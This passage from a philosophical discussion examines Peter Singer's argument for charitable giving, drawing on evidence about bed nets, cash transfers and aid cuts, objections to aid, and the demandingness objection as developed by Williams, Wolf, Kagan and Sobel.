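At the more cautious $11,000 per life, she would save about 2, 11 or 22 people over her working life. If the cost per life rose 3 per cent a year faster than her income, the total in the last row would fall from 44 lives to 26. Even so, someone on an ordinary American salary who gives a tenth of it for 40 years can expect to save more people than most doctors or firefighters could name as having saved. The table counts only deaths prevented. GiveWell attributes about 30 per cent of the main benefits of nets in Nigeria to the higher incomes that children earn as adults if they escape malaria when young.

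### Gifts that save nobody in particular

The fractions in the table are expected values, which are averages over all possible outcomes, weighted by how likely each one is. A $600 gift for nets saves a ninth of a life on average, but there is roughly a 90 per cent chance that it prevents no death and a small chance that it prevents one or more.

A donor won't find out which child her donation saved. GiveWell (2024) gives an example in which $3,000 pays for seasonal malaria medicine for 498 children in Nigeria. The medicine also protects older children around them by reducing transmission. About four children in the two groups would normally die of malaria each year, about three of them in the season when the medicine works. The medicine prevents 1.3 of those deaths, or one after allowing for what other funders would have done. Nearly all the 498 children would have survived anyway, and the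 parents of a child who would have died can't know this.

Singer's premise covers suffering as well as death, and a gift is much more certain to prevent suffering than death. Far more of the 498 children would have fallen ill than died, and the medicine prevents most of those illnesses. So even a donor whose gift saves no lives can be almost sure that it spared some children a bad fever.

A small chance of saving a life still counts, as it did in the example of nets ordered in lots of 100,000. If 27 people each give $200 for nets, together they can expect to prevent one death, and it is hard to see how each could be blameless for refusing because her own gift would probably not save anyone. A person might reasonably decline to spend $200 on one chance in a million of saving a life, but here the chance is about one in 27.

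Chance also matters less as gifts add up. If each death prevented is independent of the others, a donor who gives 1 per cent of income for 40 years, at $5,500 per life saved, has only about a 1 per cent chance of saving nobody.

Giving more often does not correct an error in the estimate, however. If malaria kills half as many children as GiveWell thinks, all of a donor's gifts for nets do about half as much good. Treatments for parasitic worms are an extreme case. Singer's book says that $50 protects an estimated 100 or more children, but GiveWell has warned that the treatments might do an enormous amount of good or almost none. If a donor gave to such a programme all her life, every gift could fail for the same reason. She can reduce that risk by supporting several programmes that work in different ways, such as GiveWell's top charities, which between them provide nets, medicine, vitamins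 and vaccines.

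## Objections to aid and to private charity

GiveWell's estimates cover what nets, medicines and vaccines do for the people who receive them. Critics of aid mostly worry instead that gifts make people or governments dependent, or leave the causes of poverty in place, and that a donor who counts only the deaths she prevents will miss these problems. If they are right, donating doesn't do the good that Singer says it does, which undermines the third premise of the basic argument.

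### Cash and dependency

In the first edition of The Life You Can Save, Singer agreed with critics who opposed giving money directly to the poor. He still opposes giving food, except after a disaster such as a drought or a flood, because imported food can ruin local markets and discourage farmers from growing a surplus. But he changed his mind about cash. In 2009 four graduate students at Harvard and MIT used their own money to give poor families in Kenya about $1,000 each, with no conditions. Many families bought metal roofs to replace thatch, which they had been renewing every year because they could never save enough for metal. The students later founded GiveDirectly, a charity that sends cash to people in extreme poverty.

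A common objection to giving poor people cash is that they will spend it on alcohol or stop working. Haushofer and Shapiro (2016), in *The short-term impact of unconditional cash transfers to the poor*, studied GiveDirectly's transfers in rural Kenya. They randomly selected villages, and then households within them, to receive cash, and compared recipients with similar households that received none. They also randomized whether the husband or the wife received the money, whether it came monthly or all at once, and whether it was worth $404 or $1,525 after adjusting for Kenyan prices. Nine months after the payments began, recipient households were consuming $193 worth of goods a month, compared with $158 for the others, and their members felt much better about their lives. In an earlier summary, Haushofer and Shapiro (2013) reported no rise in spending on alcohol or tobacco, and a 30 per cent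 fall in the likelihood that a recipient had gone to bed hungry in the past week.

Nine months is too short to rule out dependency, and Shapiro is one of GiveDirectly's founders. In 2019 Singer left open whether a guaranteed income would make people more dependent than a single gift would. By then GiveDirectly had started a trial in which it promised some Kenyan villages a basic income for 12 years. Banerjee, Faye and colleagues (2023) report in *Universal Basic Income* that, in the early results, people in those villages worked as much overall as before, but many left wage jobs to work for themselves, and the villages had more businesses with higher revenues. Two of these researchers are also founders of GiveDirectly, and the payments have years to run, but the results so far do not support the idea that a secure income makes poor people idle.

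The largest study covers a programme that gave $1,000 to more than 10,500 households in 653 Kenyan villages between 2015 and 2017. The money came in three instalments over eight months and equalled about three quarters of a household's yearly spending. The villages that received it were picked at random, and GiveDirectly chose households with thatched roofs, as a rough test of poverty. In 2023 researchers asked families about every birth and child death since 2011, covering more than 100,000 births. Walker, Shankar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Cash Transfers Save Lives?*, estimate that among recipients the cash cut deaths before the first birthday by 48 per cent, from about 40 per 1,000 births to about 21, and deaths before the fifth birthday by 45 per cent.

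Among recipients, women who were in the last three months of pregnancy, or had given birth in the past three months, worked 24 fewer hours a week, a cut of about half. Men and other women worked as much as before. Poor women in this part of Kenya often do hard physical labour until shortly before they give birth, so those who worked less had good reason to. Recipients were also much more likely to give birth in a hospital, and deaths from complications of pregnancy and birth fell most.

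The result is surprisingly large, and it relies on families remembering births from as long as 12 years earlier. Births also rose by about 10 per cent while the money was being paid out, so the babies might have had healthier or better-off parents than usual. Walker and colleagues reply that deaths fell most among babies conceived before their parents knew they would get any money. They also conclude that cash helps only when it arrives close to the birth. To reach this conclusion, they dropped the method they had announced in advance, because it implied that cash increased deaths at every stage of pregnancy, which contradicted their main result. That seems sensible, but the finding about timing deserves less trust than the overall fall in deaths.

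Infant deaths in the recipient villages went back up once the payments ended, because families had spent the money fairly soon and a woman who gave birth two years later had none left to pay for a hospital. This does not show that recipients had become dependent on aid. They were still consuming at least 10 per cent more than other families three to seven years on.

Cash is an expensive way to save lives. Walker and colleagues estimate that the programme prevented 86 child deaths, at a cost of more than $120,000 each. They think giving the money only to women in late pregnancy could reduce this to about $39,000, still about nine times GiveWell's estimate of the cost of saving a life with malaria medicine. GiveDirectly says on its website that its programmes will always cost more per life saved than the leading health programmes. The trials matter to Singer mainly because cash ought to be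 the gift most likely to make people dependent, and it doesn't seem to do so. Bed nets seem even less likely to discourage work, since malaria can keep people from working.

### Official aid and health programmes

When Singer promoted the first edition on the radio, callers often told him that rich countries had given poor ones huge sums, yet millions of people were still extremely poor. He replies that annual child deaths fell from about 12.5 million in 1990 to 5.5 million in 2015, and that on every day of those 25 years newspapers could have reported that 746 fewer children had died than the day before. The daily figure is wrong. Deaths per day fell by about 19,000 over the whole period, an average of about two fewer than the day before, or roughly 770 fewer than on the same day a year earlier. The fall is still enormous, but these figures don't show that aid caused it.

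Rich countries have given less aid than many people suppose. In 2018 the United States gave 0.17 per cent of its national income in official aid, and the average rich donor country gave 0.38 per cent. In a 2015 survey, Americans guessed on average that 26 per cent of federal spending went to foreign aid, but the actual share was less than 1 per cent.

William Easterly, an economist at New York University and formerly at the World Bank, made the best-known version of the complaint that aid is ineffective in *The White Man's Burden* (2006). He wrote that the West had spent $2.3 trillion on aid over five decades and had still not got 12-cent medicines to children at risk of dying from malaria. He blames planners who set grand targets from far away and suffer no consequences when they miss them. He prefers people who try small things, find out from the intended users whether they work, and drop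 the failures.

The $2.3 trillion in aid comes to about $15 per person per year when spread over 50 years and the roughly three billion people who lived in poor countries on average during that time. It would be surprising if that amount had ended poverty, even with no waste. Donor governments also used much of the money to win allies during the Cold War. Easterly's best example, that cheap medicines never reached the children who needed them, hardly counts against Singer, because it is a good reason to support a charity that checks that the medicines arrive.

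Angus Deaton, who won the 2015 Nobel prize in economics, raises a problem that better planning wouldn't fix. In *The Great Escape* (2013), he argues that a government becomes capable and honest when it has to raise taxes from its citizens and therefore give them something in return. A government that gets much of its budget from abroad has less need of their consent, so large amounts of aid can weaken the institutions that countries need to grow out of poverty. But Deaton accepts that foreign-funded health programmes, such as vaccination campaigns, have saved millions of lives. His main claim is about how total aid affects countries' development, and someone can accept it and still believe that bed nets keep children alive.

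In early 2025 the Trump administration froze US foreign aid and then cancelled many programmes run by USAID, the government's aid agency. If those programmes had mostly wasted money, few people would have died when they stopped. Several groups tried to estimate how many deaths the cuts would cause.

The Center for Global Development (2025), a Washington think tank, estimated the lives lost to aid cuts by assuming that every $3,457 of health aid and every $17,837 of humanitarian and food aid had been saving one life. In *Evaluating the impact of two decades of USAID interventions*, Cavalcanti, de Sales and colleagues (2025) compared 133 countries from 2001 to 2021, found that death rates were lower where USAID had spent more per person, and projected what would happen if nearly all of that spending disappeared. A team led from the same Brazilian university as that study then examined aid from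 all donors to 93 countries. CNN's *One year on from dismantling of USAID* gives the team's projection on current trends, and i-Base's *US funding cuts set to drive 23 million excess deaths* gives one for much deeper cuts.

| Source | Assumption | Additional deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Center for Global Development | Fall in US spending in 2025, compared with 2023 or 2024 | 510,000 to 1 million in a year |
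| Center for Global Development | Fall in new US commitments, compared with 2023 or 2024 | 670,000 to 1.6 million a year |
| Cavalcanti and colleagues | Almost all USAID programmes end | 14 million by 2030 |
| CNN | Aid from all donors keeps falling at the current rate | 9.4 million by 2030 |
| i-Base | Severe cuts | 22.6 million by 2030 (range 16.3 to 29.3 million) |

These figures are all estimates, not counts of actual deaths. The Center for Global Development started from an assumption about how many lives each dollar saves, so its figures can't show that aid works. It also assumed that the cancelled programmes were as good as the average, although officials spared some of the most important ones, and it left out money from anyone who stepped in. The Center says that without data from the ground, any estimate "remains guesswork".

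Cavalcanti and colleagues did try to measure what aid had achieved, but countries that got more from USAID may differ from others in ways that also affect death rates. The researchers adjusted for many of these differences. A critic writing in Reason, a libertarian magazine, objects that they didn't commit to a list of adjustments in advance, so they could have picked the ones that gave a striking result. *I tried reproducing that Lancet study about USAID cuts*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes an attempt to repeat part of the analysis without all the adjustments, which produced a much weaker result. That doesn't refute the original, since the adjustments are meant to account for real differences between countries, but it suggests that the 14 million figure depends heavily on them.

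Better evidence comes from Zambia, where clinics recorded the deaths. NPR's *It's the first study to gauge what actually happened with HIV deaths* (2026) reports on research led by Dean Karlan, who was USAID's chief economist until he resigned in February 2025. USAID supported HIV clinics in the south of the country, and the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) supported those in the north. The freeze shut down USAID's work for several months but disrupted the CDC's for only a week or two. In the first three months, HIV tests fell by 22 per cent, and 44 per cent fewer people started taking drugs that prevent infection. Deaths began to rise after 10 to 15 months. Among patients in the regions USAID had supported, they rose by 26 per cent, or 625 additional deaths.

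The two halves of Zambia differ in other ways, and the drought of 2024 hit the south hardest. But the deaths came at about the time one would expect interrupted HIV treatment to start killing people. Marco Rubio, the US secretary of state, had said that nobody died because of the cuts, and that is now very hard to believe.

The Zambian deaths are strong evidence that a particular health programme was saving lives, which is the kind of claim Singer needs. They also give Deaton some support, because they show that Zambia had come to depend on politicians in Washington. His view suggests that governments will do more for their citizens when donors leave, as Nigeria's did. Its lawmakers quickly added $200 million to the health budget, and the health minister said that "the responsibility to provide healthcare for our citizens ultimately rests on us". But US health aid to Nigeria may have fallen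 by about $500 million that year, and the Center for Global Development thinks few countries at a similar income level did as much as Nigeria. Even if losing aid makes governments better in the long run, many people die before their governments replace it.

### Harms that donors don't count

Larry Temkin, a moral philosopher at Rutgers University, supported aid organisations for decades until reading Deaton made him doubt them. In *Being Good in a World of Need* (2022), he worries that aid can harm people whom the charity never meets. Aid agencies pay better than local hospitals and ministries, so they hire away doctors and officials whom a poor country needs. Corrupt leaders take a share of the money, and armed groups take a share of the supplies. In a notorious case after the 1994 genocide in Rwanda, agencies fed more than a million refugees in camps that the killers controlled. The killers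 used the food to feed their men and control the other refugees, which led the French section of Doctors Without Borders to withdraw.

Temkin also suggests that what is right for each donor may be wrong for all of them together. One gift saves a child and weakens a government imperceptibly, but the damage from millions of gifts might be worse than the deaths they prevent. This is a fair warning, but it isn't a true conflict between one donor and the group, because if all the gifts together do more harm than good, so does the average gift. Each donor should count her share of the harm, however small, just as she counts a small chance of saving a life. She then has to ask how large the harm is, and Temkin doesn't claim to know.

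Leif Wenar, a philosopher at Stanford, attacked charity evaluators more directly in his 2024 Wired essay *The Deaths of Effective Altruism*. He complains that they tell donors how many lives a gift will save but say far too little about whom it might hurt. Some people fish with their bed nets, for example, which can damage fish stocks that others rely on. Drug companies have to list side effects, and it is hard to see why a charity that advertises a price per life should do less. GiveWell does adjust its estimates for problems with a charity or its nets, but a donor who sees only "$5,500 per life" wouldn't know it.

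Good trials can detect some hidden harms. A common worry about cash is that it raises prices for neighbours who got nothing. In the Kenyan programme, prices rose by about 0.2 per cent, and neighbours' incomes rose because recipients spent most of their money locally. Walker and colleagues found no increase in infant deaths among families who received no cash, and some evidence of a decrease among the poorest of them. They also checked whether the additional births had overcrowded hospitals, but the average hospital delivered only about four babies a week. GiveWell's check on nets in Congo counted child deaths from all causes, so any harm from the nets that killed young children would have reduced the measured fall in deaths.

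A trial that compares villages with and without bed nets can't detect a harm that reaches the whole country. If foreign money leads a health ministry to neglect its work, both groups of villages are affected, so comparing them won't reveal the harm. Temkin and Deaton are therefore right that even a perfect trial can leave out something important. A donor has to rely on judgement here, and the risk varies a lot between programmes. Food in a war zone is easy to steal and valuable to soldiers, whereas a bed net is worth a few dollars. The Against Malaria Foundation also supplies nets for campaigns that governments run, so the charity is less likely to draw people away from public service.

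Temkin thinks affluent people still have strong reasons to help people in need, but he is much less sure than Singer that giving to international aid organisations is the way to do it.

### Charity as a band-aid

Other critics accept that charities help people but think they help in the wrong way. Paul Gomberg, who mainly blames capitalism for poverty, thinks that philanthropy leads to "political quietism".

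In *World Poverty and Human Rights* (2002), Thomas Pogge points out that under international rules, any group that seizes control of a country can sell its oil and borrow money in its name. The rules therefore reward coups and dictatorship, and leave citizens to repay the debts. Rich countries also protect drug patents that make new medicines too expensive for poor people. Pogge concludes that citizens of rich countries are helping to harm the poor, and that their duty to stop is stricter than their duty to give.

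Alice Crary, a philosopher at the New School, criticises the movement Singer inspired in *Against "Effective Altruism"* (2021). She thinks its demand for measurable results steers money towards bed nets and pills and away from political movements, whose effects nobody can measure in advance. Deaton also favours political action. In a 2015 exchange with Singer in *Boston Review*, he wrote that he tells students who want to relieve suffering to go to Washington or London and oppose the harm that rich countries do.

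Singer answers by asking whether you can describe the change you want, describe a feasible path to it, and do anything to make it more likely. He thinks anyone who can't do all three would do better to reduce the suffering of some people now, since being unable to solve a problem is no reason not to relieve its effects.

This is a reasonable test, but Singer applies it unfairly when he says that the twentieth century's alternatives to capitalism all turned out badly. That may answer Gomberg, but Pogge wants to change the rules on loans, oil and patents, and similar campaigns have succeeded. In 2000 a year of HIV treatment cost more than $10,000 per patient. Campaigners demanded cheap copies of the patented drugs, an Indian company called Cipla offered them for $350 a year in 2001, and prices kept falling. The campaigners knew what they wanted, how it could happen and how public pressure would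 help. But some patients couldn't afford even $350. From 2003 the US government paid for treatment through PEPFAR, which funded the Zambian clinics, so patients there needed both the campaign and the aid.

The third question is the hardest for a campaigner, because one person rarely makes much difference to whether a reform happens. This gives Singer only a limited objection, since a small gift for nets also has only a small chance of preventing a death. Suppose a reform would prevent 100,000 deaths, and a gift of $5,500 to the campaign raises its chance of success by one in 100,000. On average that gift prevents one death, the same as $5,500 spent on nets. Crary is right that nobody could measure such a chance. But this also weakens the case for giving to the campaign, which may just as well have no chance at all, or may make things worse, and a donor can't run a trial to find out.

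Gomberg's objection about quietism depends on whether people who give become less active in politics, and some surely do. Singer asks his readers to be politically active as well as to give. He tells them to learn how little aid their governments give and to press their representatives for more and better aid, and he mentions that Oxfam campaigns for fairer treatment of poor countries as well as providing relief.

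### Population

Audiences also tell Singer that the planet has too many people, so saving children now will only mean more deaths later, when the food runs out. Thomas Malthus, an English clergyman, predicted inevitable famine two centuries ago. In 1968 the biologist Paul Ehrlich wrote that hundreds of millions of people would starve by 1985. In the 1970s Garrett Hardin, an ecologist, wanted to cut off aid to countries such as India and Bangladesh on these grounds. Both countries now have far more people, and their populations are better fed than in the 1970s.

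Newer projections further weaken the overpopulation objection. Singer's 2019 edition cites projections of 11.2 billion people by 2100, with 794 million in Nigeria. The United Nations' 2024 projections have the world's population peaking at about 10.3 billion in the 2080s and then falling, with Nigeria below 500 million in 2100. The world already grows more than enough food. Singer notes that farmers feed 36 per cent of the calories from crops to animals, which return only 12 per cent of those calories as meat, milk and eggs.

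Parents who expect some of their children to die tend to have more children, and women have fewer as countries become richer and girls stay at school longer. In the 1990s, women in the Indian state of Kerala, most of whom could read, had only 1.7 children each, although the state was poor. In the Kenyan cash trial, births rose only temporarily, and the number of children a woman had over her lifetime didn't change. Anyone who still worries about population can pay for contraception. Singer cites a World Health Organization figure of 214 million women in developing countries who wanted to avoid pregnancy but weren't using a modern method.

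### What would defeat the third premise

The third premise is true if even one charity can use an ordinary person's donation to reduce suffering or prevent deaths. To refute it, a critic has to show that the best charities do about as much harm as good and that donors have nowhere better to send their money, which examples of failed aid don't establish on their own.

To outweigh their benefit, bed nets would have to do a great deal of harm, by weakening the government or in some other way. GiveWell expects its grant for nets in Congo to prevent 67,000 deaths, so the harm would have to be about as bad as that many deaths. Harm on that scale is conceivable, because Congo has over 100 million people and killing one in 1,500 would be enough. No trial could rule it out. But the critic would also have to show that the nets caused the damage, rather than the much larger sums that governments and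 international agencies spend, and nobody has done so. When a health programme stopped in Zambia, the first result was more deaths.

Even if critics were right about every health charity, their objections would not rule out giving cash. A donor could send a Kenyan family $1,000, most of what it spends in a year, without giving the Kenyan government anything. To show that this does no good, a critic would need evidence that it leaves recipients or their neighbours worse off, but the trials found that both gained. Cash saves far fewer lives per dollar than bed nets, but Singer's first premise covers suffering as well as death, and a family suffers less when it eats every day and sleeps under a sound roof.

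Pogge and Crary could defeat the premise only by showing that charity reduces the chance of reform so much that the poor lose more than they gain. If they show only that political campaigns do more good per dollar than bed nets, donors should give to the campaigns instead. Singer would have to count these campaigns as "effective charities," but donors would owe as much money as before.

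## The objection that the argument demands too much

If good charities work, a reader who wants to keep her money has to find fault with the sacrifice principle instead. Most people's first complaint is that it asks too much. Philosophers call this the demandingness objection, and as an argument it runs:

1. If the sacrifice principle is true, nearly everyone in rich countries acts wrongly on most days.
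2. Morality does not ask that much of people.
3. So the sacrifice principle is false.

The objection is that Singer's argument implies that almost everyone in a rich country acts wrongly, and that an argument with this implication must be unsound. The conclusion follows from these two claims. Singer more or less accepts the first, since almost everyone in a rich country regularly buys things they don't need, but he rejects the second. Some critics defend it by pointing out that hardly anyone thinks ordinary spending is wrong, or that people can't live by such a principle. Others say that a person who did live by it would no longer have a life of her own, or that it turns every generous act into a duty, so that nothing is supererogatory (good but not required).

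### What people believe and what they can do

In 1972 Singer replied that how people judge has nothing to do with whether his conclusion is valid. He had derived the conclusion from a principle, and anyone who disliked it had to show what was wrong with the principle. He was disputing ordinary opinion about charity, so he didn't think critics could cite that opinion against him.

Singer cannot simply dismiss the common opinion that his argument demands too much, because he also appeals to common opinion when he asks about the child drowning in the pond. He needs a reason to trust what people think about the child and distrust what they think about their own spending. One reason is that affluent people benefit from believing that their spending is innocent, but gain nothing from believing that the passer-by should wade in. Braddock (2013), in *Defusing the demandingness objection*, argues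 more generally that our feeling that a duty is too demanding has unreliable causes, so it is poor evidence against a moral view.

Self-interest doesn't so easily explain people's reaction to the example of Harriet Tubman, which Sobel uses in *Understanding the Demandingness Objection* to show why people find the objection convincing. Tubman escaped from slavery in Maryland and went back between 13 and 19 times to lead out between 70 and 300 people. She had seizures, slave owners offered rewards for her capture, and she travelled in winter because fewer people were about. She could probably have made one more journey, but Sobel thinks it would be outrageous to call her selfish because she didn't.

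His target is consequentialism, but the sacrifice principle seems to condemn Tubman too. Even on his lowest figures, she freed nearly four people per journey, and four people's freedom matters more than a risk to one person's freedom and life. Singer and Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek have suggested that utilitarians should praise someone like Tubman, because criticising her would put people off morality altogether. That is a good reason not to say that she acted wrongly, but it doesn't make it any easier to believe that she did.

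The complaint that people can't live up to the principle is weaker. The principle never requires the impossible, because it applies only to people who "have the power" to prevent something bad. Critics must mean that it requires more than people will do. In 1972, Singer discussed a version of this worry that he found in Henry Sidgwick and J. O. Urmson. If moralists tell people to refrain from murder and also to give away everything they don't need, people may do neither. This is a reason to be careful about which rules to teach, and it is why Singer recommends the much lower public standard. But in The Life You Can Save he denies that it excuses anyone deciding how much she herself should give. He writes that human nature may explain why he doesn't donate all his spare cash, but doesn't justify it.

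### Williams on integrity

The British philosopher Bernard Williams made the best-known case that a moral theory can leave people without lives of their own. His 1973 critique of utilitarianism gives two examples. In the first, George, an unemployed chemist who hates chemical and biological weapons, is offered a job developing them. If he turns it down, a more enthusiastic chemist will take it and get further. In the second, Jim, a traveller in South America, comes upon an army captain who is about to have twenty captives shot. The captain offers to free nineteen of them if Jim shoots one. If Jim refuses, the captain's gunman, Pedro, will shoot all twenty.

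A utilitarian will tell George to take the job and Jim to shoot. Williams thought this was probably right about Jim, but objected to how easily the utilitarian reaches these answers. The utilitarian counts George's hatred of weapons work as one more preference to add up, although it is part of who he is. Williams thought it absurd to ask a person to set aside his deepest commitments whenever other people's interests add up to more. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bernard Williams* describes much of his work as an attempt to show how moral theory can avoid alienating people from their deepest values and life projects.

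Bernard Williams's examples of George and Jim do little to weaken Singer's argument. Singer's 1972 principle does not require anyone to prevent harm by doing something wrong in itself, and George can say that making chemical and biological weapons is wrong in itself. Singer also asks mainly for money, and few people's identity depends on buying bottled water or a new coat.

But some people's deepest commitments are expensive. Suppose a woman spends $20,000 a year of her own money keeping a small theatre open. At $5,500 per life, that money could save three or four children a year. She would hardly claim that the theatre is nearly as important as their lives, so the principle implies that she should close it, and the same would be true of any expensive project she took up instead. This is Williams's objection, and it doesn't depend on Singer being a utilitarian.

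One answer is that morality already sometimes requires people to give up projects they care deeply about. Someone who could keep her theatre open only by stealing from her neighbours would have to close it, however much it meant to her. Sobel (2007) argues in *The Impotence of the Demandingness Objection* that Williams's complaint about having to give up such projects is convincing only when the project requires nothing worse than not helping others. Anyone who uses the complaint against Singer has to show that failing to help is less serious than doing harm.

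Ashford (2000), in *Utilitarianism, Integrity, and Partiality*, argues that integrity itself commits people to extremely demanding duties as the world is now, even on Williams's own account of what people owe. This might apply to the theatre owner, who probably thinks of herself as someone who wouldn't let a child die for the sake of a play. If her money could save a child, she can't keep the theatre and still believe this about herself unless she finds a good reason why the two cases differ.

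### Wolf on moral saints

In *Moral Saints* (1982), the American philosopher Susan Wolf questions whether anyone should want to be as good as possible. She defines a moral saint as someone whose every action is as morally good as it can be, and is glad that neither she nor the people she cares about most are saints. Her Loving Saint finds his happiness in making others happy, so he gives up his fishing trips without regret. She suspects that he is blind to part of what life offers. Her Rational Saint wants the same things as everyone else but denies himself out of duty, which makes her suspect self-hatred or a fear of damnation.

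Someone who spends all his time feeding the hungry or raising money for Oxfam isn't reading Victorian novels, playing the oboe or improving his backhand. A good life doesn't require any one of these, but a life with nothing of the kind seems "strangely barren" to Susan Wolf. A moral saint also has to look for the best in people, so he can't enjoy sarcastic humour and may not feel free to laugh at the Marx Brothers.

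Wolf grants that people dislike saints partly because saints make them feel guilty. But she argues that saints also lack qualities worth having, such as the skill of a great chef or baseball player, and that people are right to admire those qualities. Adams (1984), in *Saints*, replies that real saints, such as Francis of Assisi, were rarely dull and fascinated almost everyone who met them. This is a fair point about historical saints, though few of them can have met Wolf's definition, which requires every action to be as morally good as possible.

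Much of Wolf's portrait of the moral saint has nothing to do with Singer's argument. A woman can give away all the money she doesn't need and still be sarcastic, borrow Dickens from the library and play tennis in the park. Singer's principle counts against her tennis only if she could use the time to earn more to give or to help people directly. It does count against expensive pursuits. Wolf says that no plausible argument could justify the labour that goes into an elaborate duck pâté when people could put it to better use, and that the same may well be true of the fine arts.

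Singer accepts that conclusion about the arts and applies it to the J. Paul Getty Museum, which reportedly paid more than $65 million for a Manet painting in 2014. At $5,500 per life, that money would have saved nearly 12,000 people. He asks whether anyone would rescue the painting from a fire instead of a child, and says giving to the arts would be noble in a world that had already met more urgent needs.

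Wolf thinks that moral reasons are not the only good reasons, and that a person can be "perfectly wonderful without being perfectly moral". She doesn't conclude that a morality this demanding is false. So a reader could agree with Singer that buying an opera ticket is wrong and with Wolf that a life with opera in it is better. This won't satisfy readers who think that buying the ticket is not wrong.

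Near the end of "Moral Saints," Wolf says that any plausible moral theory must count some good acts as going beyond duty, because there are moral reasons to want people to live full lives. But she has already admitted that the happiness a fuller life would add is "pathetically small" compared with what the same person could do for the sick and starving. If so, the moral reason to go to the opera is also weak, and it is hard to see how it could outweigh a child's life.

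### Kagan and the case for extreme demands

Singer's argument leaves some room for supererogatory acts, those that go beyond duty. Someone who dies saving a stranger gives up something as important as what she saves, so the principle doesn't require her to do it. But it rules out the everyday kind, in which an affluent person gives $100 and deserves thanks for doing more than she had to.

Most people believe that the best thing to do is sometimes optional, but philosophers have found it hard to explain how. Kagan, in *Does Consequentialism Demand Too Much?*, examines three attempts from around 1980, including those of Thomas Nagel and David Heyd. Nagel holds that a woman who longs to be a first-rate pianist has reasons to practise that nobody else has, and that these can outweigh her reasons to help others. But if they do and she gives up the piano to help, she acts against the stronger reasons,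 so her sacrifice looks like a mistake when it should look admirable. Heyd holds that nobody can compare the strength of the two kinds of reason. She is then free to choose either, but she is also free to let someone die when she could save him without giving up anything.

Samuel Scheffler would let people count their own interests for more than other people's, up to some fixed multiple. Kagan objects that this would let someone kill a rich uncle to inherit $10,000. Most people think nobody has to pay $10,000 to save a stranger, so the multiple must be large enough for a person's own $10,000 to outweigh someone else's life. The inheritance would then outweigh the uncle's life too. Scheffler could avoid this by adding a rule against harming people, but he rejects such rules.

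Kagan thinks that if nobody can defend the belief that morality has limits, the belief may be wrong. In *The limits of morality* (Kagan, 1989), he concedes that his view is deeply counterintuitive and seems outrageously extreme in its demands, but maintains that "it is true."

The failure of three arguments doesn't prove this, since people knew that murder was wrong long before anyone had a good theory of why. Kagan's method also leads him to conclusions that most of Singer's readers won't want to accept. In his *Précis of The limits of morality* (1991), he explains that the book also attacks the common belief that some acts are forbidden even when they would do more good overall. If a reader still believes, without being able to prove it, that she may not kill one innocent person to save two, she can also reasonably believe that morality leaves her some room for the piano.

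### Whose costs count

Sobel's 2007 article gives the most damaging reply to the objection. In its example, Joe has two healthy kidneys and could live a decent but somewhat reduced life with one. Sally will die unless she gets one of them. Most people think a morality that requires Joe to give her a kidney is too demanding of him. But Sally could complain that a morality that lets him refuse is even more demanding of her, since she would die, while he would lose only a kidney.

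Anyone who dismisses Sally's complaint must believe that the losses morality requires of one person count for more than the losses it allows another to suffer. That belief may be true, but it contradicts consequentialism. So the demandingness objection can't be the basic reason for rejecting a demanding morality, because people find it convincing only if they have already rejected such a morality. *Is Consequentialism More Demanding?* (2016) applies the same thought to wealth, and points out that the worst-off lose far more under moderate views of what people owe than the rich lose under consequentialism.

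Abolition in Maryland cost some slaveholders most of their wealth, and nobody now thinks this was too much to require of them. So the size of the loss can't be why people find Singer's argument too demanding. They must think it matters that the slaveholders were doing harm, whereas affluent people who don't give are only failing to help.

Some critics object that the repeated sacrifices a demanding morality requires add up to too much over a lifetime. Sobel replies that if everyone complied with consequentialism, the average person would do at least as well over a lifetime as under any other morality. Someone who didn't know whether she would be born in Chicago or in a Ugandan village would have little reason to consider consequentialism more demanding than the alternatives.

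In his later article, Sobel mentions a possible reason for giving special weight to required costs. Perhaps morality must always give people strong reasons to do what it requires. If so, it can't require so much of Joe that he no longer has a good reason to comply. This limit doesn't protect Sally, because morality isn't requiring her to do anything. If this works, it rules out ruinous demands but does little to rule out small ones, since an affluent person plainly has a strong reason to give up a holiday to save a child.

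People can also reject extreme demands because they believe in strong rights. Davis calls it supererogatory, meaning good but not required, to give up something priceless of one's own for the sake of something priceless to someone else, so Joe may keep his kidney. This is a real alternative to Singer's view, but few of the things Singer wants people to stop buying are priceless to anyone.

Rejecting utilitarianism does not necessarily make morality less demanding. T. M. Scanlon's contractualism judges acts by principles that nobody could reasonably reject. Ashford (2003), in *The demandingness of Scanlon's contractualism*, argues that in the world as it now is, contractualism's duties to people in need are not much less demanding than utilitarian ones.

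### Does giving a tenth hurt?

William MacAskill, Andreas Mogensen and Toby Ord, philosophers linked to the effective altruism movement, try to avoid the objection by asking for less. In *Giving isn't demanding* (2018) they defend the "very weak principle of sacrifice", that most middle-class people in affluent countries ought to use at least 10 per cent of their income to improve other people's lives effectively. By middle-class they mean the top half of earners, except for people with unusually high living costs, such as people who need expensive care for a disability. They measure how demanding a duty is by how much it reduces the giver's well-being, compared with what is at stake for others.

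Aloyo (2023), in *Effective altruism, tithing, and a principle of progressive giving*, summarises evidence that Americans who earn 10 per cent less than others are on average only about 0.1 points less happy on a ten-point scale. Giving may also make people happier, which would offset some of the loss. MacAskill went further in a 2011 post on the Oxford Uehiro Centre's blog, writing that income makes little difference to happiness once people have the basics, and that giving produces a "warm glow" that can last for weeks. Mogensen (2014), in *Giving without sacrifice?*, adds that people tend to overestimate how strongly and for how long events will affect them, so they probably expect to miss the money more than they would.

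The claim that money hardly matters is too strong. In *Long-run Effects of Lottery Wealth on Psychological Well-being*, Lindqvist, Östling and Cesarini (2018) surveyed Swedish lottery players and found that winners of large prizes were more satisfied with their lives for over a decade, with no sign that the effect was fading. The effects on happiness and mental health were much smaller. But the argument in the 2018 chapter requires only that losing a tenth of a comfortable income does little damage, which is compatible with a lasting benefit from a large prize.

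The evidence on how giving affects the giver is also weaker than it appears. MacAskill, Mogensen and Ord admit that in one study they rely on, nobody had to give up money they had already planned to spend on themselves. Aloyo adds that comparing two people with different incomes ignores the fact that people mind losing money more than they enjoy gaining the same amount. Someone who gives grudgingly may feel worse, at least for a while, than someone who never had the money. He knows of no study on the effect of giving away 10 per cent that accounts for the fact that the few people who do it want to.

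Aloyo also imagines a school secretary in New York who takes home $40,000 a year, or $3,333 a month. A typical one-bedroom flat cost about $2,700 a month in 2019, which would leave him $633. Giving a tenth of his income would take $333 of that. If he also has a small child in day care, at around $1,250 a month, he is in debt before he gives anything. He could share a flat or move, but Aloyo doubts that many people would call this a very weak sacrifice. Aloyo seems right, and MacAskill, Mogensen and Ord would do better to exempt such people explicitly.

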